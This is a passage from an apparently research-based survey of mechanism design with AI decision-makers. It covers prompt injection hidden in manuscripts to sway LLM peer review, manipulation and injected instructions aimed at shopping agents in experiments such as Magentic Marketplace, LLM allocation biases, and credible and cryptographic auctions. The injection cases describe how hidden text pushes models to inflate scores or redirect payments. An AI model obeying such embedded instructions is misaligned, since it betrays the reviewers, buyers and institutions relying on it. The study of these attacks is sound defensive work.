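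### Reports that change the rule

In strategic classification, applicants change their features while the rule stays fixed. When a language model makes the decision, an applicant can also change the rule through prompt injection, which is placing text in material the model reads so that the model obeys it as an instruction. Raising the pass mark from 60 to 70 doesn't help against a document that can make the model award 95. Prompt injection is also about as easy for a weak applicant as for a strong one, so an applicant's willingness to use it is little evidence of merit.

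*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) traces the technique's prominence to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information. Job applicants then began to hide instructions in their résumés, in white text on a white background. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported the same practice in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries (Crouse, 2025, *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*). According to *Smithsonian* magazine, the journal *Nature* then did its own count and found 18 papers, whose authors claimed affiliation with 44 institutions in 11 countries.

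Lin also found 18 papers with hidden instructions, all on the same public server for unreviewed papers. Searches of four other servers found none. In 15 of the papers, the instruction was to be favourable or to recommend acceptance. The other three supplied an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The count is a lower bound, because authors could hide an instruction in the version they submit for confidential review and delete it before publishing.

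Some authors called the practice inappropriate, but others defended it as a trap for reviewers who break rules against using AI. Lin replies that a real trap would use a neutral instruction, such as a request to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. The instructions in these papers all favoured their authors. Rules for reviewers were inconsistent at the time. Among the top 100 medical journals, 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. The ICLR machine-learning conference now classes hidden instructions by authors as research misconduct.

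Estimates of how well such instructions work vary widely. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, hidden instructions did not change the output when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a larger test with 12 models and 898 papers from two leading AI conferences. They placed an instruction at the start of each paper that looked like an ordinary notice to human readers but was extracted by software, then compared the resulting reviews with the same models' reviews of the papers without it. The instruction raised low-scoring papers to acceptance-level ratings in a substantial fraction of cases, though the effect differed greatly between model families.

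Li and colleagues also found that the models tended to overrate weak papers even without an instruction. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rated one conference's papers 2.43 points higher than human reviewers did on a ten-point scale, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated papers from two other years about half a point lower than humans did. A conference that switched models would in effect change its acceptance threshold. Most of the models also criticised unclear writing less often than humans did.

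Some review systems resist injection better than others. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), one system gave the language model each page as both text and an image, and the image did not show the hidden instruction. This system's scores changed least on average, but the changes had a standard deviation of about two points, so some papers' scores still moved a lot. By one measure, another system was only mildly affected, possibly because its final judgement came from a second model that never received the instruction. Lin suggests screening papers by comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text it recognises in an image of the page. This would find hidden instructions but not persuasion in visible text.

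Another option is to give the model less to decide. Lin reports that the AAAI conference began providing an AI review of every paper alongside the human reviews in its 2026 round. The AI reviews contain a summary, literature checks and technical criticism but no score, so an author who manipulates one cannot directly raise a score that decides acceptance. A flattering review could still influence the people who read it.

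### What a sales pitch is worth to a shopping agent

Sellers can influence a shopping agent without injecting any instructions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and tags. All three models they tested favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. The estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner about 37% of the time and the one in its least favoured position about 4% of the time. Telling the models to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect.

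Allouah and colleagues then had another AI system rewrite a product's description using competitors' sales data. After a single rewrite, the product's market share rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. A seller cannot rely on such a gain for long, because a model update can change which products it favors. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row, and sales shifted substantially between products.

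Tactics are hard to compare by how much they change market share, because many of them work almost every time when the competing products are otherwise identical. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure the effect in money. They offer a model two matched products, add one sentence of marketing to the first, and raise its price until the model chooses it only half the time. If this happens when the first product is priced at 112 and the second at 100, the sentence is worth a 12% premium. Among six sentences or framings that each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, the premium ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

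A seller can use this premium to help decide whether to make a marketing claim, and a buyer can use it to see what the agent's susceptibility costs. But paying more may be justified if, for example, 10,000 people really have bought a pair of headphones. The premium measures bias more clearly when two sentences state the same fact differently, such as "nine in ten buyers keep the product" and "one in ten buyers returns it." This difference in wording also produced one of the largest premiums.

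Claims that sound like evidence tend to influence models most. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested marketing copy for an invented brand that had the same specifications as an established competitor. Claims of authority or popularity overcame the established brand's lead 50–73% of the time, while anchoring, scarcity and warnings about loss did so about 10–13% of the time. Models that learn to discount hard selling may therefore still be swayed by false evidence, which is harder for a buyer's agent to check.

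An agent also has preferences that nobody chose. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same 3,600 choices between New York hotels. Five of the models, all small, picked the first hotel listed 88–100% of the time, so whoever ordered the list controlled most of their bookings. The other 23 models responded to the hotels' features in different ways. GPT-5.4's bookings averaged $247 a night, and those of Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini averaged $393. GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for one more point in a hotel's review score, while the smallest model in its family would pay $500. If the user hasn't stated a preference, the choice of model partly determines how much the user spends.

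### Magentic Marketplace

These experiments have a single model choose from a fixed list. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a whole market in which AI agents act for both buyers and sellers. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask them questions, receive priced offers and pay. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, invented the customers and businesses for two settings, Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

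Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain is

gain = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average. Buying it for $10 from a restaurant with outdoor seating brings a gain of $12, while paying $9 at a restaurant without it loses $9. The measure is strict, since a customer would probably still get some benefit from the second meal.

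The experiments covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models. When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain. When the agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models still beat two simple baselines, which picked either a random business with the right menu or the cheapest such business without checking the extras.

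In one restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they had found. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result is weak evidence of how it performs when it reasons for longer.

In the manipulation experiments, a business could put one of five kinds of text in its description:

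- false credentials and awards
- invented reviews and claims of popularity
- warnings about competitors, such as a risk of food poisoning
- a simple injected instruction to choose the business
- a stronger injected instruction, presented as an emergency, that told agents to avoid competitors

The researchers used honest descriptions as the comparison and counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually averaged fewer than one payment, though Gemini averaged 1.6 under the stronger injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two of the open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and injected instructions often redirected all of their payments. The two open models also paid more to businesses that claimed false credentials or popularity.

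Agents that resisted manipulation did not necessarily compare offers carefully. Every model favoured the first offer, accepting it in 60–100% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some conditions. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 when choosing contractors, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the general advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, and warn that businesses might invest in speed instead of quality or price.

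Accepting the first offer harms the customer only when a better one would have followed. The researchers suspect that this partly explains why longer search results lowered customers' gains. The market's rules may also be part of the problem. If the market held all offers until a deadline and then delivered them together, no seller could win by making the first offer, though the order of the list could still matter. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top left corner of Allouah and colleagues' shop but showed almost no preference for position among the three search results in Bansal and colleagues' market, so findings from one layout may not apply to another.

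Bansal and colleagues note that the data are synthetic and that neither agents nor businesses learn from earlier deals. In a real market, customers could leave bad reviews and sellers could refine their tactics. The researchers suggest keeping people in control of important purchases. All the models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and the later studies of shopping agents don't repeat the injection tests on newer ones. Kireyev includes GPT-5.4 but tests only preferences, and most of the models that Buecheler and colleagues tested are older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is therefore unclear how much of this weakness remains in current systems.

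### How language models share things out

A language model can also divide something scarce among several people without a stated formula, and its choices then reveal an implicit rule. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to hand out a series of tasks, each representing an opportunity to work, to 12 recipients. The recipients were smaller AI models of differing ability, so giving more tasks to the strongest got more done but shared the work less equally.

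Shi and colleagues measured efficiency as successful tasks per unit of cost, and inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one recipient gets them all. Their overall score was efficiency multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, and they compared the models with simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Overall score |
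|---|---|---|---|
| Give the task to whoever has had the fewest | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Give the task to one of the most efficient | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Two one-line rules did better than all 20 models, and choosing at random did better than 15 of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are utilitarian, accepting inequality for the sake of total output. Every model did allocate less equally than random choice, but the most efficient model scored only 69.46 on efficiency, while the rule that aimed for efficiency scored 122.19. The models seem to have roughly favored recipients who looked strong, which reduced equality without gaining much of the available output.

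The overall score is itself a value judgement, and combining the two measures differently would rank the allocators differently. The recipients were also programs with no needs. The most important finding for a mechanism's security is that the allocation depended on things that should be irrelevant. Limiting the length of the models' answers made them favour efficiency more, and threats or temptations in the prompt pushed them towards more equal results. This matters for security because someone who benefits from an allocation may be able to write part of the prompt.

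Models also differ from people in what they consider a fair share. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, showed models and 150 people the same divisions of ten items among four individuals and asked whether they would accept their own share or swap it. The models were much more likely than people to insist on envy-freeness, meaning that nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Some people accepted swaps that helped someone else at their own expense, but the models almost never did. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of the main models, gave the same answer as the matched person 61% of the time, less often than Phi-4-14B, a much smaller model. Respondents judged only their own shares, so the results don't show how the models would divide things among others. But the models' reasoning followed the wording of the question more than the properties of the division, which is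 a serious weakness in a model used as a decision rule.

An institution could use a language model only to extract facts from applications, such as years of experience, and use a published formula to make the decision. This would prevent applicants from persuading the model to decide in their favor, though they could still mislead it about the facts.

### Making honesty pay

Some designs keep the language model's output open-ended and change the incentives of the people trying to influence it. In 2023, Paul Dütting and other researchers proposed one such design, the token auction, for advertisers who want to shape the same AI-written text. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a set of probabilities. In the token auction, each advertiser has its own model and submits a bid, and the operator combines the models' probabilities, giving more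 weight to higher bids.

Suppose a ferry company bids 3 and a hotel bids 1, and the next word will be either "boat" or "spa". The ferry company's model gives "boat" a probability of 80%, and the hotel's gives it 20%. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by the bids, gives "boat" a probability of ¾ × 80% + ¼ × 20% = 65%. A higher bid from the ferry company always raises this probability, just as raising a bid in an ordinary auction never reduces what the bidder wins.

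Following Vickrey's idea, the ferry company pays the lowest bid that would have produced the word. The operator draws a random number between 0 and 1 without looking at the bids, and writes "boat" if the combined probability is higher than that number. If the number is 0.5, "boat" appears whenever the company bids more than 1, so the company pays 1 even if it bid 30. Honest bidding is in the company's interest for the same reason as in a second-price auction.

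The guarantee covers the bids but takes the advertisers' models as given. If the ferry company supplied a model that always chose "boat", the combined probability of "boat" would rise from 65% to 80%, the probability its honest model gives that word. With the same random number, the price would also fall from 1 to 0.6. The operator of such an auction therefore needs some control over the models as well as the bids. The auction also does not account for the reader, who may want neither a boat nor a spa.

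A related problem arises when an AI system summarises web pages. Each page's owner wants to appear in the summary, and the system often can't check who is right. Peer prediction, a method studied by economists, scores people by comparing their answers. A simple version takes how often two sources agree about the same claim and subtracts how often they would agree about two unrelated claims.

Suppose two sources assess many claims, half of them true, and each source's score is how often they agree about the same claim minus how often they agree about unrelated ones. If both are accurate and honest, they always agree about the same claim and agree about unrelated ones half the time, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A source that calls everything true agrees with the honest one half the time in both comparisons and scores 0. A source that lies about one claim in ten, split evenly between true and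 false claims, scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If a higher score brings more exposure, a source gets the most exposure by being honest, as long as the other source is honest too.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) applies this idea to AI summaries. Its method splits a draft summary into separate claims, works out each source's position on them, and removes sources with low scores before writing the final version. Its weakness is that it depends on the other sources being honest. If ten websites repeat the same falsehood, they agree with one another, and a single accurate source among them would look unreliable. The method also relies on a language model to work out what each source claims, so whoever writes a source could word it to mislead that model.

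## Whether the operator follows the announced rule

The token auction rewards an honest bid only if the operator draws the random number without looking at the bids. A second-price auction depends on its operator in the same way. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 7 and submit honest sealed bids. The winner should pay 7. An operator who tells the winner that the other bid was 9.9 earns 2.9 more, and the winner's gain falls from 3 to 0.1. The winner can't detect this alone, since a rival might well have bid 9.9, and the loser sees the same result either way. The two bidders could catch the operator only by comparing their bids.

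Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, model an operator who talks to each bidder separately, as if by telephone. They call a departure from the rules safe if what each bidder sees could also have happened under the rules, given some values for the other bidders. An auction is credible if no safe departure earns the operator more, on average, than following the rules. The second-price auction fails this test, and auctioneers have exploited this weakness. One in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when it was well above the next-highest bid. In 2017 an advertising industry newsletter reported that some online auctioneers raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in.

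Strategyproofness concerns the participants' incentives, while credibility concerns the operator's, and an auction can have either property without the other. Strategyproofness assumes that the operator applies the announced rule. A bidder who expects the operator to break it and charge just under their bid has the same reason to bid below their value as in an auction where the winner pays their own bid.

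### Why no sealed auction has everything

In their main result, Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction of one item that maximises the seller's average revenue can be sealed and one-shot, strategyproof, and credible all at once. The result assumes that the bidders' values are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution and that only the winner pays. The second-price auction is sealed and strategyproof, the first-price auction is sealed and credible, and the ascending auction is strategyproof and credible.

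In a sealed auction, the winner has a reason to bid less than their value if the price depends on their own bid. If the price depends on the other bids, the operator, who has seen them all, can misstate them. A first-price auction prevents this misstatement from affecting the price because the winner pays their own bid and so already knows the price. The operator could still sell to a lower bidder, but would receive less money.

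An ascending auction instead discourages cheating by keeping the operator from learning the winner's exact value. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so the most profitable reserve price (the lowest at which the seller will sell) is 5. The price rises until the weaker bidder drops out at 7. The operator now knows only that the other bidder's value is between 7 and 10. Ending the auction there earns 7 for certain, while inventing a rival bid to push the price to 8 would lead to a sale only two times in three, for an average of 5.33.

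This argument depends on the reserve price. If the seller has set none and the weaker bidder drops out at 2, the seller earns 2 by stopping there. If the seller instead pretends that the weaker bidder is still in until the price reaches 5, it makes a sale five times in eight and earns 3.13 on average. An ascending auction is therefore credible only when its reserve price is the most profitable one.

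The revelation principle does not carry over to credibility. A program that collects everyone's values and runs the ascending auction internally is still strategyproof, but its operator sees those values before setting the price.

The ascending auction also takes time, because the number of rounds depends on both the number of bidders and how finely their values can differ. Advertising exchanges have to finish each auction before a web page loads. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) reports that demand for transparency led major exchanges to switch from second-price to first-price auctions, giving up strategyproofness to gain credibility.

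### When the operator is software

Publishing the rule is the traditional way to hold an operator to it. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) describes how participants can check the announced rule in advance and the outcome afterwards, so any departure becomes public and punishable. Publishing the code can do the same for software, but it does not guarantee that the bids are real. If the operator adds an invented bid of 9.9 to real bids of 10 and 7, a correct second-price program will charge the winner 9.9 instead of 7.

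A system that learns from past bids can also estimate each bidder's value and set a different reserve price for each. If it uses last week's bids to set this week's reserves before bidding opens, the operator breaks no rule, although bidders who bid honestly last week can pay more as a result. If it adjusts the reserves after this week's bids arrive, the operator has broken the rule. A bidder who sees only their own reserve price can't tell which happened.

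Even in a first-price auction, a seller whose costs are private can profit by misstating the reserve price. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) give an example in which two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the item costs the seller either 0 or 0.7. The most profitable reserve price is 1 at the lower cost and 2 at the higher one. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0 announces a reserve of 1 to the first bidder and receives a bid of 1.67. A seller who follows the rules can expect no more than that. If the seller instead tells the second bidder that the reserve is 2, the second bidder pays 2 half the time, and otherwise the seller still has the first bid, for an average of 1.83. The second bidder can't detect the lie, because an honest seller with the higher cost would also have announced a reserve of 2.

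Banchio and colleagues prove that, with private costs of this kind, no sealed one-shot auction can be both credible and as profitable as possible. Bidders who expect the trick will bid less, so the seller loses by being unable to commit to the rule. An ascending auction can still be both credible and as profitable as possible. So can a first-price auction if the seller publicly announces the reserve price, unless the seller strikes a deal with one bidder before the announcement. The proof concerns costs, but a platform's private forecast of demand can also change its most profitable reserve price, which would give the platform a similar excuse.

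*Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) assumes an even weaker promise from the operator. It describes platforms that collect information through conversations or surveys and may update their algorithm before using that information. Bidders also can't credibly refuse a price above their own bid, because the offer may come later and under another name. In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, each does best to bid half their value. A platform that receives a bid of 5 can work out that the value is 10 and ask for 10. With a single buyer, the only outcome possible under these assumptions is a fixed price of 5, which no message from the buyer can change. The short preprint gives a formal proof only for the single buyer, but it illustrates why people might hesitate to tell a platform's assistant what they would pay.

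### Auto-bidding when the reserve price can move

An advertiser who distrusts the operator can also choose what to reveal. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) compares two instructions that an advertiser can give an auto-bidder: a marginal bid, which is the most the advertiser will pay for any one customer, and a target, which is the most they will pay per customer on average. Given a target, the auto-bidder wins as many customers as it can within that average. In theory, a profit-maximising advertiser should prefer the marginal bid because it directly limits the cost of each extra customer, but many advertisers use targets.

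Their model has four stages:

1. The operator announces a second-price auction with a reserve price for every advertising slot.
2. The advertiser chooses an instruction and gives the auto-bidder a number.
3. The operator may change the reserve price, separately for each slot and each advertiser.
4. The auto-bidder places the bids, and the operator allocates the slots and collects the payments.

Both instructions lead to the same outcome if the operator can commit to skipping the third stage, and to very different outcomes if it can't. Suppose the websites that own five slots set minimum prices of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each slot brings the advertiser one customer worth 9, and nobody else is bidding.

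| Instruction | Reserve price at the third stage | Slots won | Total paid | Advertiser's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal bid of 9 | Unchanged | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Marginal bid of 9 | Raised to 9 | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Marginal bid of 4 | Raised to 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Target average of 5 | Unchanged | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Target average of 5 | Raised to 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

An operator who sees a marginal bid of 9 raises every price to 9 and takes the advertiser's whole gain. The advertiser can protect itself by bidding less, but its gain is then at most 10. If the advertiser instead sets a target average price of 5, a higher reserve makes the auto-bidder reach that average after buying fewer slots, and the operator's revenue falls from 20 to 10. The operator therefore does best by leaving the reserve alone, and the advertiser keeps its gain of 16.

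Mehta and Perlroth prove that with a single advertiser, the target format has an equilibrium in which the operator announces a reserve price of zero and keeps to it. With several advertisers, they show that an advertiser who believes the operator will adjust prices still prefers the target format, but they could not determine the effect on revenue. In one of their cases, the operator keeps its word but the advertiser wrongly expects it not to, and the resulting loss of revenue can be arbitrarily large.

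Both researchers work at Google, which sells this form of bidding. Their result gives a possible reason for advertisers to choose targets, but it isn't evidence that advertisers choose them for that reason. They mention simpler explanations, such as the effort of managing detailed bids. They also note that repeated dealings and outside audits, which the model leaves out, can reduce the problem. The model lets the operator change only reserve prices or rival bids, and assumes that the auto-bidder faithfully pursues the target. When the operator also supplies the auto-bidder, the advertiser has to trust the auto-bidder too, including its count of customers.

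### Locking in the bids

Cryptography can limit what the operator can do. Ferreira and Weinberg use a commitment scheme, in which a bidder commits to a bid by sharing a scrambled version that reveals nothing about it and can later be opened only to the original number. Their auction has two rounds. First, each bidder sends the operator a commitment, and the operator forwards all the commitments to everyone. Then each bidder opens their bid, and the operator forwards the opened bids, so everyone can compute the winner and the price.

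The operator can still pose as a bidder. Suppose unopened bids count as zero and the real bids are 10 and 7. The operator can commit to invented bids of 8, 9, 11 and 12, wait until the real bids are open, and then open only the 8 and the 9. This raises the second-highest bid, which the winner pays, from 7 to 9. In Ferreira and Weinberg's design, anyone who commits to a bid and does not open it therefore pays a fine, which goes to the winner. With a fine of 2 per bid, the operator would pay 4 for the two sealed bids to gain 2.

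The operator could also submit a single fake bid of 9 and hope to open it. This is profitable if the highest real bid is 10, but if it is 8, the operator must either open the 9 and lose the sale or pay the fine. A fake bid chosen before seeing the real bids works like a higher reserve price, and the auction already uses the most profitable reserve.

Whether a large enough fine exists depends on how common very high values are among buyers. The auction is fully credible when such values are at least as rare as in an exponential distribution. When they are somewhat more common, Ferreira and Weinberg can bring the gain from cheating below any fraction of revenue they choose, but can't eliminate it. For the wider class of distributions that auction theorists usually assume, a large enough fine may not exist, even with one buyer.

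Part of the difficulty is that every message passes through the operator. Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2024), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, describe an operator who hides one real bidder from another. The operator asks Ada to open her bid, learns that it is 7, and only then shows Ben a commitment to an invented bid slightly above 7. Ada believes that she and Ben are the only bidders, and Ben doesn't know that Ada is bidding. The invented bid depends on a real one, which the commitments were meant to prevent.

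In their version, every message goes to everyone at once, for example over a public blockchain:

1. Each bidder broadcasts a commitment and pays a deposit.
2. The operator broadcasts that bidding has closed.
3. Each bidder broadcasts the opened bid.
4. The operator runs a second-price auction with a reserve price on the opened bids.
5. Bidders who opened their bids get their deposits back, and the winner receives the rest.

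The operator can still add fake bids but can no longer delay, delete or tailor anyone's messages. Chitra and colleagues prove that this restriction makes the two-round auction credible for distributions of bidders' values with much heavier tails, including many in which a few bidders have enormous values. The auction is still not credible for some distributions at the edge of the usual class. They also describe an ascending version from earlier work that needs no assumption about values but has no upper limit on the number of rounds. Both two-round designs reveal every opened bid to every bidder, and a company may not want its competitors to see its bids.

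Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, prove that the same three-way conflict arises in markets with shared, limited capacity when buyers compete for the same bottleneck. Their running example is a personal AI agent that buys computing services for its user while moving through a smart building. In their simulated markets, invented bids moved an amount equal to 0.9–2.2% of total welfare from the buyers to the operator, while subtler changes to payments moved less than 0.02%. Total welfare did not fall in either case, so a regulator who looked only at overall efficiency would find nothing wrong.

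Commitments or public broadcast also solve the problem in these markets, as long as someone checks the list of participants. Without that check, the researchers' verification program accepted an invented bidder. They also propose removing the operator's incentive by separating the operator from the payments. This works only if the operator has no stake in the payments, and even a small ownership share brings the incentive back. Under either remedy, a supplier who receives a share of the payments can still understate its capacity.

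### Proving that a hidden rule was applied

Publishing the code is unattractive to a seller whose rule reveals costs or other trade secrets. Goethe once tried to learn what his publisher would pay for a poem by leaving a secret minimum price with his lawyer. The lawyer leaked it, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount. Canetti and colleagues show how a seller can keep its rule secret without a trusted intermediary, using zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

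The operator first publishes a commitment to the whole rule, with a proof that the hidden rule is strategyproof and never leaves an honest participant worse off. The participants then send their reports. Finally, the operator announces the outcome, with a proof that the committed rule produces that outcome from those reports.

Suppose the hidden rule is a price of 5, and everyone knows that the price is a whole number from 0 to 7. The operator writes it in binary as 101 and commits to each digit separately. Two public numbers represent the digits 0 and 1. To commit to a digit, the operator raises its public number to a secret random power and publishes the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Revealing the power later proves which digit the operator chose. Finding a power that fits the other digit would mean solving a problem that much of internet security relies on being infeasible.

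If the buyer reports a value of 6, the operator opens the digits and the buyer pays 5. If the buyer reports 2, the operator has to prove that the price is at least 3 without revealing the price. A three-digit binary number is at least 3 exactly when its first or second digit is 1 and its first or third digit is 1. A known procedure lets the operator prove each of these either-or statements without showing which half is true, so the buyer learns only that the price is above 2.

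The operator can also prove that a hidden rule is strategyproof, meaning that no buyer can gain by misreporting their value. Suppose the rule offers a half chance of getting the item for 4, then the other half for 2 more, and stops at the first price that exceeds half the buyer's reported value. A buyer who values the item at 7 gets nothing by reporting 7, but by reporting 8 gets the item for 6 and gains 1. Canetti and colleagues show that a rule of this form is strategyproof exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. The operator can prove that this holds while keeping both prices secret.

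These examples need so little computation that a smartwatch could run them. They would need replacing if quantum computers became powerful enough to solve the underlying problem. Canetti and colleagues also prove that a protocol exists for any rule, but the designer must already have a formal proof that the rule is strategyproof, which the cryptography then hides.

This requirement is the obstacle for learned rules. RegretNet's auctions usually let bidders gain slightly from misreporting, so the operator cannot prove that they are strategyproof. The operator could still commit to the network's weights before bidding and prove that those weights produced the outcome. Bidders would then know that the operator had not changed the weights after seeing their bids, but not whether a different bid would have served them better. The operator would need to make a new commitment each time it retrained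 the network.

Designs such as GemNet are better candidates because their structure makes honest bidding optimal, and a designer could in principle write out the reason as a formal proof. The method also works for weaker properties, so an operator who could prove an upper limit on incentive regret could certify that limit instead. Curry and colleagues' solver comes close, but each of its results covers only one bidder at one set of values.

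Any such proof is further off for a language model that scores tenders, because nobody has formally defined an honest tender. An operator who claimed that an AI official could not be corrupted might prove that the official's program ran unaltered on every tender, but that program might still award the contract to a supplier who had hidden an instruction in its tender.

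## Instructing an agent that learns to bid

A bidder can do badly even when the operator follows the auction's rules exactly. Nobody gains by lying to the operator of a second-price auction, but users of auto-bidders also have to decide what to tell their own program. Telling it the truth is not always best, because the program may adjust its bids over thousands of auctions as the results come in.

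### How a program learns to bid

Designers usually judge such programs by their learning regret, which is how much less a program earned than the best single bid would have earned in the same auctions. Suppose a program bids for a user with a value of 10 in three second-price auctions. It bids 5, 8 and 8, and the rival bids 7, 4 and 9. The program wins only the second auction and earns 10 − 4 = 6. A bid of 10 every time would have won all three and earned 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, so the learning regret is 4. If u(b, rₜ) is the payoff from bidding b when the rivals bid rₜ in auction t, and bₜ is the program's actual bid, then:

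learning regret = max over b of Σ u(b, rₜ) − Σ u(bₜ, rₜ)

An algorithm is no-regret if its learning regret per auction shrinks towards zero as the auctions continue. Incentive regret instead measures what a participant could gain by misreporting to a mechanism.

The multiplicative-weights rule is a standard no-regret algorithm. It starts every possible bid at a weight of 1 and chooses each bid with probability proportional to its weight. After each auction, it multiplies each bid's weight by e^(ηu), where u is what that bid would have earned and η, the learning rate, controls how strongly the program reacts.

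Suppose the user's value is 1, the program can bid 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and η is 0.2. In a second-price auction against a rival bid of 0.5, a bid of 0.25 earns nothing and keeps its weight of 1. The other two bids would each earn 0.5, so their weights rise to e^0.1, or about 1.105. The probability of bidding 0.25 falls from 33.3% to 31.1%. After 50 such auctions, it is about 1 in 300. The weights on 0.75 and 1 stay equal, because both bids win at the same price.

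*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls an algorithm mean-based if it almost never chooses a bid whose total earnings so far are clearly lower than the best bid's. Multiplicative weights and several other common algorithms have this property. The paper also cites evidence that most advertisers on Microsoft's Bing search engine bid in a way consistent with no-regret learning.

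### The game between the users

A no-regret guarantee is not enough reason for users to tell a bidding algorithm their true value. The algorithm will do nearly as well as the best fixed bid for whatever value it receives, but regret is calculated with the rival's bids held fixed. If the rival also uses a learning program, the rival's bids depend on how the first program behaves, and therefore on the value its user gave it.

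*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses this as a meta-game in which each user chooses what value to declare to their own agent. The agents then play the same auction many times. Each agent tries to maximise its payoff at the declared value, while the user's payoff is the average result at the true value. The meta-game is manipulation-free if honest declarations form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user can gain by changing only their own declaration.

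In the main example, two agents that learn with multiplicative weights bid against each other in repeated second-price auctions. One has a declared value of 1 and the other 0.5. If both learned to bid their declared values, the first would win and pay 0.5. In the simulation, it wins almost every auction but pays only about 0.27 on average.

The price is low because the weaker agent stops learning. At first both agents try bids across their whole range. The stronger agent soon learns to bid above 0.5. The weaker agent then loses with any bid and earns zero, so its weights stop changing. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5, with somewhat more weight on the higher ones because they won a few early auctions. These losing bids set the winner's price. Bidding 0.5 would be the weaker agent's safest choice, but it can no longer learn this from its results.

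Suppose a user's true value is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.5. If both declare honestly, the user's agent loses and earns nothing. If the user declares 1 instead, the agent wins and pays about 0.27, for an average gain of 0.13 per auction. The lie works because it changes what the rival's agent learns. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the gain rises further as the declared value rises, because the rival's agent wins fewer of the early auctions that would have taught it to bid higher.

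Exaggerating can also lose the user money. The average price is at least about half of the rival's declared value, so a user with a value of 0.4 would pay at least about 0.45 against a rival who declares 0.9. Exaggerating is therefore better only against some declarations, and a user who doesn't know the rival's value has no declaration that is always best, even though the underlying auction is strategyproof.

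The seller also loses, receiving 0.27 instead of 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan expect a smaller loss with many advertisers whose values vary. They assume that the agents never bid above their declared values.

### When the winner pays their own bid

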